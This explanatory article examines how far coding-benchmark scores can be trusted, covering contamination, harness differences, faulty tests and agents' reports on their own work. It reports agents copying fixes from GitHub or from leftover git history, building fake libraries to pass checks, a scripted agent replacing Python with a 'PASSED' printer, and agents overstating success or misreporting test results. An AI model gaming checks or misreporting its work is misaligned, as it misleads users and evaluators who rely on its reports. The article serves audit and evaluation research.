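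A model with internet access can look up the answers to some programming tests, because the fixes for old public bugs are on GitHub. Liu and Han discarded their early runs with web access, in which 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts fetched the official fix. Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied the reference patch from GitHub on 351 of the Pro tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The difference of 114 tasks is almost 16 percentage points on a 731-task benchmark, though variation between runs may explain some of it. Epoch AI cuts off the network and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the fix.

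### When someone else runs the same model

In 2025 DeepSeek reported that its R1-0528 model scored 57.6% on SWE-bench Verified, while Brand and Denain measured 33% for it. The two tests used different harnesses, and Brand and Denain noticed that some models often failed to call the tools in their harness, which ended the attempt. An outside tester has no stake in the score but may not get a model to perform as well as its developer can.

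More recent results agree more closely. The Opus 5 system card gives FrontierBench scores from both Harbor, an outside evaluator, and Anthropic. The benchmark has 74 hard command-line tasks. Harbor measured 43.3% for Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic's best result was 44.4%. For Claude Fable 5 the figures were 33.8% and 33.7%, and for Claude Opus 4.8 they were 21.1% and 18.7%. The largest gap was for a competitor's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 34.4% in Harbor's test with OpenAI's Codex harness and 37.5% in Anthropic's test with mini-SWE-agent.

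Fable 5's score of 33.7% includes work by Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's safety filters intervened in 26% of Fable 5's attempts and passed the blocked requests to that model.

Teams submit their own results to SWE-bench's open leaderboards, so a place there doesn't mean that an outsider ran the test. *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) counted 133 entries for Verified by September 2025, 74 of them from companies. Fewer than half of the companies' entries had open source code, so outsiders could not rerun most of those systems. SWE-bench's staff also maintain a "Bash Only" leaderboard, for which they run every model themselves in mini-SWE-agent. They tested a new generation of models in February 2026, and Willison (2026) welcomed the results in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* because the labs had not reported them themselves.

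DeepSWE has a similar arrangement. Datacurve runs each model on its leaderboard in mini-SWE-agent, four times per task and without internet access, as Epoch AI explains. But in autumn 2026 several developers published DeepSWE v1.1 scores from their own runs, and LLM Reference lists these beside Datacurve's:

| Model | Score | Run by | Harness | Other settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder Full | 79.0% | Meta | Not recorded | Maximum effort |
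| Gemini 4 Argon | 77.9% | Google DeepMind | mini-SWE-agent | Highest effort |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 75.5% | Moonshot | Claude Code | Maximum effort |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.3% | Anthropic | Not named | Average of five attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | Datacurve | mini-SWE-agent | Extra-high effort, four attempts |
| LongCat-2.5 | 64.6% | Meituan | mini-SWE-agent | Average of three attempts |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 58.7% | Alibaba | Better of two | Smaller context limit |

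Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 1.2 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2, but Moonshot ran its model in a competitor's harness and Anthropic did not say which harness it used. A difference in harnesses could easily account for a gap that small.

### Sampling error

It could also come from chance. A score on a limited number of tasks is an estimate of how the system would do on other tasks of the same kind. If a system solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the typical size of the chance error, called the standard error, is

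√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

A score of 70% on DeepSWE's 113 tasks has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/113) ≈ 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points. For a score of 80% on SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, the standard error is about 1.8 points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors in each direction, so the first system's true success rate could plausibly be from 62% to 78%, and the second's from about 76.5% to 83.5%.

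Attempting 113 tasks five times each gives a less precise score than attempting 565 different tasks once, because repetition averages out the variation between runs but not the variation due to which tasks the builders chose. If each source accounts for half of the variance, five attempts per task reduce the standard error from 4.3 points to 3.3, and no number of attempts can bring it below 3.0.

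Testing two systems on the same tasks gives both the same mix of easy and hard ones, which removes some of the error from a comparison. The analyst looks at the tasks that only one system solved. Liu and Han calculate that this method would detect a 5-point difference four times out of five with 445 tasks, but a 13-point difference only about half the time with 45 tasks.

Liu and Han's own data include the kind of false alarm that could easily appear in a launch post. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger task set, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, a statistically significant difference. When they combined the two runs, the difference shrank to 1.8 points and was no longer significant.

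The first five models in the DeepSWE table score within 4.9 points of one another, a difference of five or six tasks, and each score has a standard error of about 4 points. Comparing the models task by task might show real differences between some of them, but that requires the result for each task, and a launch table contains only percentages.

### What launch documents disclose and omit

The system card for Claude Opus 5 gives the reasoning effort, the number of attempts, the maximum context and, for FrontierBench, how often Anthropic's safety filters intervened. It does not name the harness behind the Verified and Pro scores. Anthropic took most of its competitors' figures from their own documents or from public leaderboards, so one row of the table can combine scores from tests that different companies ran in different ways.

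On Pro, for example, the card lists 79.2% for Opus 5 and 64.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When Dan and colleagues tested both models on V2 with the same time limit and network restrictions, Opus 5 scored 99.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.5%. This means that nobody can tell from the card how much of the 14.6-point lead on Pro came from the models. It doesn't prove that the lead was an artifact, because scores that close to 100% leave little room for a gap.

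Some developers warn about contamination in their launch documents. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites two examples from that year. OpenAI marked GPT-5.5's Pro score with an asterisk and a note that "labs have noted evidence of memorization". In a footnote to the release of Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic said that its memorization screens had flagged some of the problems in three versions of SWE-bench. To correct a score for memorization, readers need, besides the warning, the score on the problems that the screens did not flag.

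Developers increasingly publish results on internal benchmarks too. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI gave no results for other companies' models and no information about what the benchmark contains or how anyone checked it. Anthropic reported an internal coding evaluation for Opus 4.7, and Cursor led its announcement of Composer 2.5 with scores on its own CursorBench. Private tasks are less likely to leak into training data, and a company that keeps its test constant can learn whether its new model beats its old one. But outsiders can't verify the scores or check whether the tasks resemble programming work.

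Launch posts also mix scores with claims that resemble demonstrations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the models helped the company's engineers complete "otherwise-infeasible software migrations" before release. To judge this claim, an outsider would need to see the migrations and the failed attempts to complete them without the models.

### The case for self-reported scores

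On the day a model comes out, its developer may be the only one that has had time to test it. Outside results can take weeks, and some testers face obstacles that the developer does not. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes evaluations in which Anthropic's filters refused some test prompts or sent them to a weaker model. Some evaluators also withheld their private test questions because Anthropic required users to let it keep prompts for 30 days.

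Developers can also afford to run a long benchmark five times at each level of effort. This advantage is smaller on short tasks. Liu and Han's attempts with Claude Opus 5.5 on the hardest Verified tasks cost about 40 cents each at list prices, so running all 500 tasks once would cost roughly $200. A developer also knows how its model is meant to receive tools and instructions, so it is less likely to get a low score because of a poor setup, as Epoch AI did before its upgrade.

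Companies sometimes publish unfavorable results. Anthropic's table shows Opus 5 scoring 68.8% on DeepSWE, behind GPT-5.6 Sol at 72.7%. On FrontierCode, Anthropic found that a short instruction to stay within the task recovered most of the marks Opus 5 lost at high effort, but it reported the scores without that instruction. One unfavorable result in a mostly favorable table does a company little harm, so such disclosures are modest evidence of honesty. The close match between Anthropic's FrontierBench results and Harbor's is better evidence, because Anthropic could not control Harbor's results.

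### An audit trail for every score

Ganhotra's article, accepted for publication in *Communications of the ACM*, proposes the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail". He worries about buyers, and imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganizes a team around the model. The director doesn't know that some solutions may have been in the model's training data or that some tests checked for things that weren't in the task description.

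The trail would accompany the score wherever it appears and cover how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the publisher did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If one part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the publisher would give a second score for that part. Ganhotra wants the same standard for internal benchmarks. He criticizes OpenAI for announcing that many Pro tasks were broken without publishing which ones, since nobody else could recalculate the existing scores.

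These requirements mostly concern task quality, so they would not reveal that a developer had left the network open or picked the better of two harnesses. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, partly addresses this by asking leaderboards to require the model, harness version, test environment and dataset version with every entry. If entries also included the result of every attempt at every task, outsiders could make paired comparisons, which they can't do with only a percentage.

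The best objection, at least for internal benchmarks, is that published tasks may end up in the next model's training data. But a company could publish the number and kinds of tasks, the review procedure and the error rate without revealing the tasks, or let an outside auditor inspect them privately. Cost is a weaker objection. The engineers who reviewed the flagged Pro tasks for Dan and colleagues needed 404 hours, which is little for a company that trains leading models.

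Enforcing this norm would be harder. Leaderboard operators can reject an entry that lacks the required details, but they don't control a company's own launch post. For launch posts, enforcement would depend on customers and journalists refusing to repeat a score published without those details.

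## Whether benchmark tests grade code correctly

Benchmark tests sometimes fail working patches and pass broken ones, so a score can be misleading even when the developer discloses every setting. Auditors have found both errors in SWE-bench, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. These auditors count a patch as correct if it does what the task asked, whether or not a maintainer would merge it.

### A missing name and a cache that stores nothing

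OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests can reject a working fix. The task comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of a program. A user complained that the diagrams ignored type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The programmer who fixed this added a function called get_annotation, and the project's new tests load that function by name. The agent sees only the complaint, which never mentions get_annotation. If it fixes the diagrams without adding a function of that name, Python stops with an error before running any tests, and the grader records a failure.

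Dan and colleagues give an example of the opposite error. A SWE-Bench Pro task asked for a cache, which stores recently used data so that a program doesn't have to fetch it again. The held-out tests covered only how the code handled errors, so a patch could pass even if its "save" function did nothing and its "load" function always reported finding nothing.

Both faults arise because programmers wrote these tests to check one particular fix, usually their own, and benchmark builders later used them to grade everyone else's. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, point out that builders usually check only that the reference patch passes the tests and the original code fails them. This doesn't show how the tests will grade any other patch.

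### Early audits looked at patches that passed

In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) examined 251 passing patches from SWE-agent with GPT-4, which then led the SWE-bench leaderboard. Three of the researchers compared each patch with the reference patch and judged that 78 (31%) were wrong, incomplete or in the wrong part of the code, and had passed because the tests were weak. For another 82 (33%), the bug report or its comments already contained the solution. Removing both groups lowered the system's score from 12.47% to 3.97%.

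That drop combines two problems, weak tests and fixes copied from bug reports. A copied patch still fixes the bug, so it was correct to pass it, although the task measured very little. Removing only the 78 patches that passed weak tests would leave 173 of 2,294 tasks solved, or about 7.5%.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied three later systems on SWE-bench Verified. They noticed that the benchmark ran only the test files that the original fix had changed. When they ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed, which lowered the systems' scores by 4.5 points on average.

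They then had a language model write tests on which an agent's patch and the reference patch would behave differently, and found such tests for 29.6% of the passing patches. Different behavior is not always wrong, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% certainly incorrect. Counting both problems, they estimated that the scores were about 6 points too high.

One example comes from SymPy, an algebra library. When a certain setting was off, SymPy rejected ordinary points because it misclassified their coordinates as imaginary numbers. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever the setting was off. This removed the error message and passed the tests, but it also made SymPy accept points whose coordinates really were imaginary.

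Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, also used a language model to write extra tests, and two of the researchers reviewed each case where an agent's patch and the reference patch gave different results. They found 36 tasks with inadequate tests in SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified, and 345 wrong patches that the benchmarks had recorded as passing. Some of these errors came from the software that reads SWE-bench's test results from a text log, not from the tests. The software misread entries that ran over two lines, so it sometimes looked for a test under the wrong name. Repairing it exposed 64 wrong patches in Lite and 79 in Verified.

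Some of the wrong patches in these audits fail on ordinary inputs. *SWE-ABS* (2026) sorts 100 patches that passed the original tests but failed stronger ones. The basic logic was wrong in 46, and another 29 fixed the main case but missed related places in the code. The rest confused data types or mishandled boundary cases.

The three audits from 2024 and 2025 all started with passing patches, so they were bound to find mainly false acceptances. To find false rejections, an auditor has to look at patches that failed the tests.

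### The failures in SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI reviewed 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, none of which its o3 model had solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had faults in the tests or description that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve, even for a very capable programmer.

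In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation, as in the pylint case. In 18.8%, they checked for behavior that the description left out. For example, one SymPy patch fixed three bugs in a function that finds roots. The task described only one, but its tests covered all three, so models often failed after fixing the bug described.

The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose from those a model had trouble with. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500 in Verified. This is a minimum, since the audit did not cover the other 362. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so there was very little room left to measure improvement.

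Later evidence supports the idea that failures are a good place to look for faults. Zhang and colleagues audited SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks built in much the same way as SWE-bench. Two language models judged each check in the tests. When either suspected a fault, coding agents wrote a different fix that followed the bug report, and the task counted as faulty only if the tests rejected such a fix. By this standard, 55% of 2,001 tasks had a test that rejected correct fixes. In a sample that the researchers used for training, the share was 74% among tasks that a small model never solved and 20% among those it sometimes solved.

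The models still had to judge whether each alternative fix was reasonable, but repairing the task descriptions was a more direct check. After Zhang and colleagues added one sentence to one task's description, the small model succeeded in seven of eight attempts, up from none. When every model fails a task, an evaluator should check whether the task is faulty before drawing conclusions about the models, although it may just be hard.

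### Evidence that models remember the answers

OpenAI also found that its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one task, for the web framework Django, the tests required a new option called edit_only that the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added an option with this name around version 4.1. The model could supply the missing name because it had information about the later release.

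OpenAI tested how common such knowledge was by giving GPT-5 the description, reference patch and tests for every task and having it question three other models for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, all three reproduced details they could hardly have guessed. GPT-5.2 wrote the exact fix for one Django bug after seeing a fragment of the bug's description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from a patched file word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task's reference patch, including the line numbers, when given only the task's ID.

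The model asking the questions had access to the answers and could have leaked them, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for leaks. Judging by the transcripts, the tested models had almost certainly seen some of the fixes before. The transcripts don't show how much this raised any score, because a model that can recite a fix when pressed might have solved the task without having seen it.

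Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, came closer to measuring the effect. They disguised the projects in SWE-bench Verified by rewording the bug reports, renaming files and functions, reordering code and rewriting the lines near each bug, without changing what the programs did. The scores of four models, most of them small, fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points, and renaming lowered them the most. As a control, they also disguised tasks created after the models' release. The models took more steps on the disguised versions of these tasks but solved about as many, so the disguise probably does not make tasks much harder.

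The drop is only a rough measure of contamination. Part of it may reflect general familiarity with popular projects such as Django, which would also help a model do real work on them. The drop may also understate contamination, because a model may still match a disguised bug to the original in its training data.

Contamination is especially harmful when the tests are also faulty. A good patch for the pylint problem can fail because it doesn't use the name get_annotation, which a model trained on pylint's fix may reproduce. OpenAI found that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen in training, and attributed this to the extra information this gave them for passing underspecified tests. It stopped publishing Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination.

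### How much of SWE-Bench Pro is broken

That recommendation lasted about five months. In July 2026, OpenAI published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of Pro's 731 public tasks. The best score on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Software first examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways.

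In one review, investigator agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, worked inside each project, where they could run the tests, inspect failed attempts and read nearby code to see whether it settled a detail the description omitted. After several independent passes, a researcher made the final decision. The review found 200 broken tasks, 27.4% of the benchmark.

In the other, five experienced engineers examined each flagged task. They formed an opinion from the description, tests and reference patch before they saw any of the automated analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%. Both reviews found four main types of flaw:

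- Overly strict tests require details of implementation that the description does not specify.
- Underspecified descriptions omit requirements that the tests enforce and that an agent could not reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete patches can pass.
- Misleading descriptions point toward the wrong behavior or contradict the tests.

Only low-coverage tests cause false acceptances. The two reviews also differed most on these tests. The engineers chose them as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents and researcher. Agents may be worse at finding them because a wrong patch that passes looks like any other success, whereas a strong model's failed attempt gives an auditor a reason to check the task.

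OpenAI estimated that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation. OpenAI was not a neutral judge, because its own models compete on this benchmark. But Dan and colleagues, whose team includes one of Pro's original builders, later changed 480 tasks (66%) for Pro V2, repairing 391 and removing 89.

The 66% includes 223 tasks where the only task-specific change was to grading files, such as a script that now ran the relevant tests instead of the whole project's, so it isn't the share of tasks that had been giving wrong grades. Without these, 257 tasks remain, or 35%, which is close to the engineers' figure. The largest group of the remaining tasks, 141, had tests with unstated requirements.

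Dan and colleagues also tested their repaired descriptions rather than relying only on a reviewer's opinion. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, wrote a solution from the new description alone, and the team kept the description only if that solution passed. In one task, agents had to list the applications on a Mac. The tests required the name "Sample", but the original description led agents to report "Sample.app". No system had solved the task in the team's earlier runs, but all five systems the team tried solved it once the description mentioned removing the ending.

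Some false rejections came from the grading software. In another task, every correct patch had to update a sample settings file, but the grader also had to change that file and couldn't if the agent had already edited it. Problems of this kind caused a total of 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 to be wrongly rejected.

### Datacurve's audit and the faults in DeepSWE

Datacurve reported trouble with Pro before OpenAI did. In May 2026, it launched DeepSWE and published an audit comparing the two benchmarks' graders. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* describes how Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and ran ten model configurations on them, with three attempts each. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the task. By that standard, Pro's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. The rates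 for DeepSWE were 0.3% and 1.1%.

Datacurve had an interest in the result, since it was introducing a rival to Pro. It also builds training data for coding models, according to the conference organizer AI Engineer (2026), so a reputation for careful tasks is good for its business. When a test suite disagrees with the language model judging the patch, either may be wrong, so the 24% includes the judge's mistakes. The 900 attempts on each benchmark also covered only 30 tasks.

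Datacurve is probably right that DeepSWE's tests are more reliable than Pro's, though. *SWEPatchTest* (2026), a separate project that needed reliable tests, used a language model to score test quality from 0 to 100, followed by human review. A cutoff of 80 kept 110 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks (97%) but only 461 of Pro's 731 (63%). The score measures features such as the strength of the checks and whether they depend on one implementation, so it can't confirm Datacurve's exact rates.

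Outsiders soon found faults in DeepSWE as well. Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, ran each reference patch through its own tests, which took less than an hour and cost under a dollar. All 113 failed on the first run, and Kim found that his server was missing a piece of software. After he installed it, four patches still failed, even when he ran each one alone. Kim did not determine whether the cause was a broken task, a flaky test (one that can pass or fail on the same code), or a change in the surrounding software since Datacurve had built the test environment. Another outsider examined a task that every model had failed on all four attempts and found that at least two of the models had trouble connecting to a web browser.

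In June, Datacurve released a revised version. *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) reports that the revision removed flaky tests, fixed problems with changed dependencies, and moved grading to a clean environment. The first two changes address two of Kim's three possible causes. The order of the top models stayed the same and most scores changed by less than 4 points, but Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 28% to 37% and GPT-5.5 at medium effort rose from 48% to 54%. Variation between runs could account for some of these changes.

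### Passes that came from the test environment

Datacurve also found that agents passed some Pro tasks by using a solution left in the test environment. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus exploited this loophole. If benchmark builders copy a project's full history into the environment and only switch the files back to an older version, the history still contains the later fix, and an agent can display it with a single command. Dan and colleagues trace this kind of leak to the original SWE-bench and then to Pro. Their V2 images contain no history of the fix, and DeepSWE v1.1 also deletes later history.

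An agent that copies the fix submits working code, so the grader is correct to pass it. But the pass is almost no evidence of programming ability, much like a pass that comes from contamination. Here, though, the agent found the answer during the test, and the log may record where.

The original Pro setup could also pass an agent that hadn't written working code, because it ran the tests in the same environment the agent had just used. Dan and colleagues showed this with a scripted agent that left the project's code alone, replaced Python itself with a program that printed "PASSED", and received full marks.

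Some real agents did something less blatant when a closed network kept them from downloading a library. They built a fake version of it outside the patch or altered the stored copy. Dan and colleagues caught Gemini, Claude Opus 5 and Inkling doing this. The solutions passed in the agents' own environments but failed when the team applied only the patch to a fresh copy of the project. A fake library inside the patch would still pass that check, so the team also searches patches for them.

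### Correcting a score for grading errors

An evaluator who knows the rates of both errors can convert an observed score into an estimate of how often the system was right. For Pro, that estimate depends on what Datacurve's rates are percentages of. Both could be shares of all attempts, or the 8.5% could be a share of wrong patches and the 24% a share of correct ones. VentureBeat's wording suggests the second reading, but a journalist's paraphrase isn't conclusive.

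Suppose a system passes 50% of its attempts. If the rates are shares of all attempts, then 8.5% of attempts passed but were wrong, and 24% failed but were correct. The true success rate is

50% − 8.5% + 24% = 65.5%.

If the rates apply to wrong and correct patches separately, let *t* be the true success rate, *a* the share of wrong patches that pass and *r* the share of correct patches that fail. The observed score *s* is made up of correct patches that pass and wrong patches that pass:

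*s* = *t*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *t*)*a*.

Solving for *t* gives

*t* = (*s* − *a*)/(1 − *a* − *r*) = (0.50 − 0.085)/(1 − 0.085 − 0.24) ≈ 61.5%.

On either reading, the published score is more than 11 points too low. Faulty tests can lower the score of a system that is usually right, because it submits many correct patches that could be rejected and few wrong ones that could be accepted. They can raise the score of a weak system for the opposite reason. If the tests accept a fraction *a* of wrong patches and reject a fraction *r* of correct ones, the two errors cancel out when the true success rate is *a*/(*a* + *r*), or about 26%. A system that is right 10% of the time would score about 15%, and one that is right 90% of the time would score about 69%.

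This helps explain why auditors in 2024 worried about inflated scores and those in 2026 worried more about correct work being marked wrong. The systems had improved, so the same kinds of fault had begun to lower their scores. The auditors' choice of patches to examine also contributed to the change in concern.

Putting the best Pro score that OpenAI cited, 80.3%, into the formula gives an impossible true success rate of 106%. At least one of Datacurve's rates must therefore be wrong for that system, if they are separate rates at all. The sample of 30 tasks may have been unrepresentative by chance, or the judge may have been too lenient. The system may also have passed faulty tests more often than Datacurve's ten configurations did because it had memorized details of the fixes or found them during the run. Correcting a score this way requires error rates measured on patches from the same system.

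### How grading errors change rankings

If the grading error rates are the same for two systems, the errors shrink the measured gap between them but don't reverse it. The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (1 − *a* − *r*), which is 0.675 with Datacurve's figures, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 6.75. Random variation can more easily hide or reverse this smaller gap.

A worse system can score higher if the tests misgrade the two systems' patches at different rates. Suppose system A solves 65% of tasks correctly and system B solves 60%, and the tests accept 8.5% of each system's wrong patches. The projects were not in A's training data, and the tests reject 24% of its correct patches. B has memorized many of the names that the tests require, so the tests reject only 10% of its correct patches. A then scores about 52% and B about 57%.

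Audits have changed leaderboard rankings. When Yu and colleagues regraded entries on SWE-bench Lite and Verified, 18 of those they examined on Lite (41%) and 11 on Verified (24%) changed rank. Amazon's coding agent had been first on Verified, ahead of one called devlo, but the regrading left them tied.

Unequal error rates may also partly explain why Claude Opus 5's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol shrank from 14.6 points on the original Pro to 3.9 on V2. If the error rates had been equal for both models and the test conditions the same, better grading would have widened the lead. Differences in test conditions, or in how the repairs and removals affected each model, could also explain the change. Measuring how much was due to grading would require regrading every patch from the original runs with the repaired tests.

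## What coding agents report about their own work

Most people who use coding agents have no held-out tests, only the agent's work report, which might end with "Fixed the empty-search crash. All tests pass." A reader can't tell from this report whether the final code passed the tests. The test program may have crashed before running any tests, or the agent may have edited the code after they passed. Even if the final code did pass, the bug may remain, because the tests may not have included a search for an empty term.

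### A false report is a different fault from bad code

Benchmarks usually grade only the code an agent delivers, but the agent's report on its work can be false even when the code is good. For example, an agent might fix a crash and then claim to have added six tests when it added four. An agent can also report accurately on bad code, as when it writes "I could not fix the crash, and the empty-search test still fails."

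A coding agent can report its work accurately, including a high score on practice cases, and still deliver a product that barely works. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other AI agents from a customer's written requirements, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. On the tasks that started from an empty folder, the finished products averaged 11.2 out of 100 on cases that the coding agents had not seen. The researchers also compared 42 final reports from these runs with the logs, the files and the feedback the agents had received, and found that these records contradicted only six of the reports. Eleven runs ended with scores of at least 90 on the practice cases, but their products averaged 9.9 on the unseen ones.

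### How often users object

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 logged sessions from 1,639 public projects. It counted a problem only if the developer corrected the agent or objected during the conversation. A language model extracted these episodes along with supporting quotations, and a second pass discarded nearly half because the quotations did not support them. Two people checked 200 of the 16,118 that remained and judged 93% of that sample genuine.

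In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent misreported its own work, usually by announcing success too early. For example, it might report a successful deployment, and the developer's next message would show that it had failed. Only breaking an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misreading what the developer wanted (26.95%) were more common. Misreporting made up 26.66% of episodes in command-line sessions, where people tend to delegate larger jobs, and 20.36% in code editors.

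These are shares of the problems users complained about, so they don't show what fraction of reports are false. They also leave out every false report the user believed.

From February 2025 to April 2026, the number of problems per user message fell while the share due to misreporting rose. That share can rise even if misreporting becomes less frequent. For example, if problems fell from 100 to 60 per thousand messages and false reports fell from 20 to 15, the share would rise from 20% to 25%. The increase was not statistically significant within editor sessions or command-line sessions alone, so some of it may reflect growing use of command-line agents. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards correct code and answers that sound complete, while accurate reporting is harder to measure and reward. They did not test this explanation.

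### What was wrong with 339 disputed claims

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) started from 1,221 of those misreporting annotations and found the original conversations in SWE-chat, a public collection of logged sessions. They kept a case if the user had challenged a claim about the work and the agent had then admitted or corrected the error, which left 395 claims.

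An agent may agree with a complaint merely because a user made it, so an admission is weak proof that the claim was wrong. The researchers therefore compared each claim with the recorded commands, outputs and files. They set aside 56 claims that the records could not settle and sorted the other 339 into four categories:

| Category | Claims | What the agent reported | What the records showed |
|---|---|---|---|
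| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | All changes for a new dropdown menu were in place | Other controls on the same page still used text boxes |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | A style check was "all clean" | The agent had filtered the output down to a line showing only that the check ran |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | One audio component was the cause of an app's silence | No test had isolated that component |
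| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | A fix was already in a pull request | The pull request had merged over an hour before the agent wrote the fix |

The counts add up to more than 339 because some claims belong to two categories.

In one case of overstated success, a program failed because its database tables were missing. The agent added code to create the tables at startup and reported that they would now exist before anything tried to use them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent reexamined its code only after the user objected. The code handled the SQL (the commands that create the tables) in chunks and discarded any chunk that began with a comment, which all of them did. The agent had treated its edit as proof of the result, a fault found in 56 of the claims. In the largest group, with 110 claims, the agent called a job complete although a required part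 was missing.

After a challenge, sorting out the problem took an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were three turns and 5.57 minutes, so a minority of long cases raised the averages. The recorded time leaves out the gap between the agent's answer and the user's next message, when users would have been reading and testing, so it understates the time users spent. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages during these exchanges, compared with 17.90% of messages sampled from other sessions. Some of that dissatisfaction was probably annoyance at software that still didn't work.

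### How many reports contain a false claim

The disputed claims can't show how often agents misreport their work, because the researchers selected only claims that were disputed and admitted, leaving out the accurate reports needed for comparison. Overstated success may also make up less than 69.3% of all false claims, because users notice a feature that doesn't work more easily than a miscounted list of files.

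To estimate how often reports are unfaithful, Yang and colleagues drew 500 other SWE-chat sessions at random and took one report from each session that had one, whether or not anyone had complained. Removing out-of-scope and unclear reports left 435. One researcher checked these against the earlier conversation and tool records, and another verified the results. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or it went beyond what the records established, but not merely because a test was missing.

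By this standard, 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained two or more. The 95% confidence interval, which accounts only for sampling error, is roughly 33% to 42%. The rate may not hold for other reports, because the sessions come from developers who chose to log their work in public, and taking one report per session gives less weight to each report from a long session. The researchers report the rate only for their sample, not for the whole dataset. Unresolved claims did not count as unfaithful, so the true share in the sample may be higher.

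*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure, with a serious mismatch between description and code in 1.7% of 23,247 pull requests written by agents. However, its automatic score relies on rough signs, such as whether a description that mentions tests comes with changes to test files. The score can't detect a false claim that the tests passed, and it might well not have flagged the database report. It also found only 55% of the mismatches that people had labeled by hand. The two studies are therefore compatible. When people classified 432 descriptions that matched the code only partly or not at all, the most common fault (45.4%) was claiming changes that the agent had not made.

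Yang and colleagues also built a detector, which gives the model GPT-6 Astra the report, the log of the work and a set of checks based on the four categories. On 2,356 claims from the random sample, it caught 87% of the unfaithful ones, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers simply asked the same model to find any unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. On macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to performance on faithful and unfaithful claims, the detector scored 93.06%, compared with 80.42% for the simple question. These results were scored against the team's own labels, which may share some of the detector's errors.

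The detector's published error rates imply that about 480 of the 2,356 claims, or one in five, were unfaithful. So most of what agents reported was accurate, but more than a third of reports contained at least one unfaithful claim.

### When the report is true and the work is unfinished

A report can describe a passed test correctly and still give no good reason to accept the patch. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026), a study from Alibaba Cloud, examines a fault in how Django displays messages. Programs often hold text briefly before showing it, and the flush command makes it appear at once. In Django's output wrapper, this command had no effect. An agent using Qwen3-Coder-30B left the command broken and instead made the wrapper flush automatically whenever it wrote text.

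The project's test writes some text, calls flush, writes more text, and then checks whether a flush happened at any point, so the automatic flushes were enough to pass it. The patch passed the other official checks too, and the agent declared the bug fixed. But when Gao cleared the record of earlier flushes and called flush by itself, nothing happened. The patch also caused a crash with outputs that had worked before, ones that accept text but have no flush command. The agent based its claim on real test results, but the claim was wrong because a faulty patch could pass the test.

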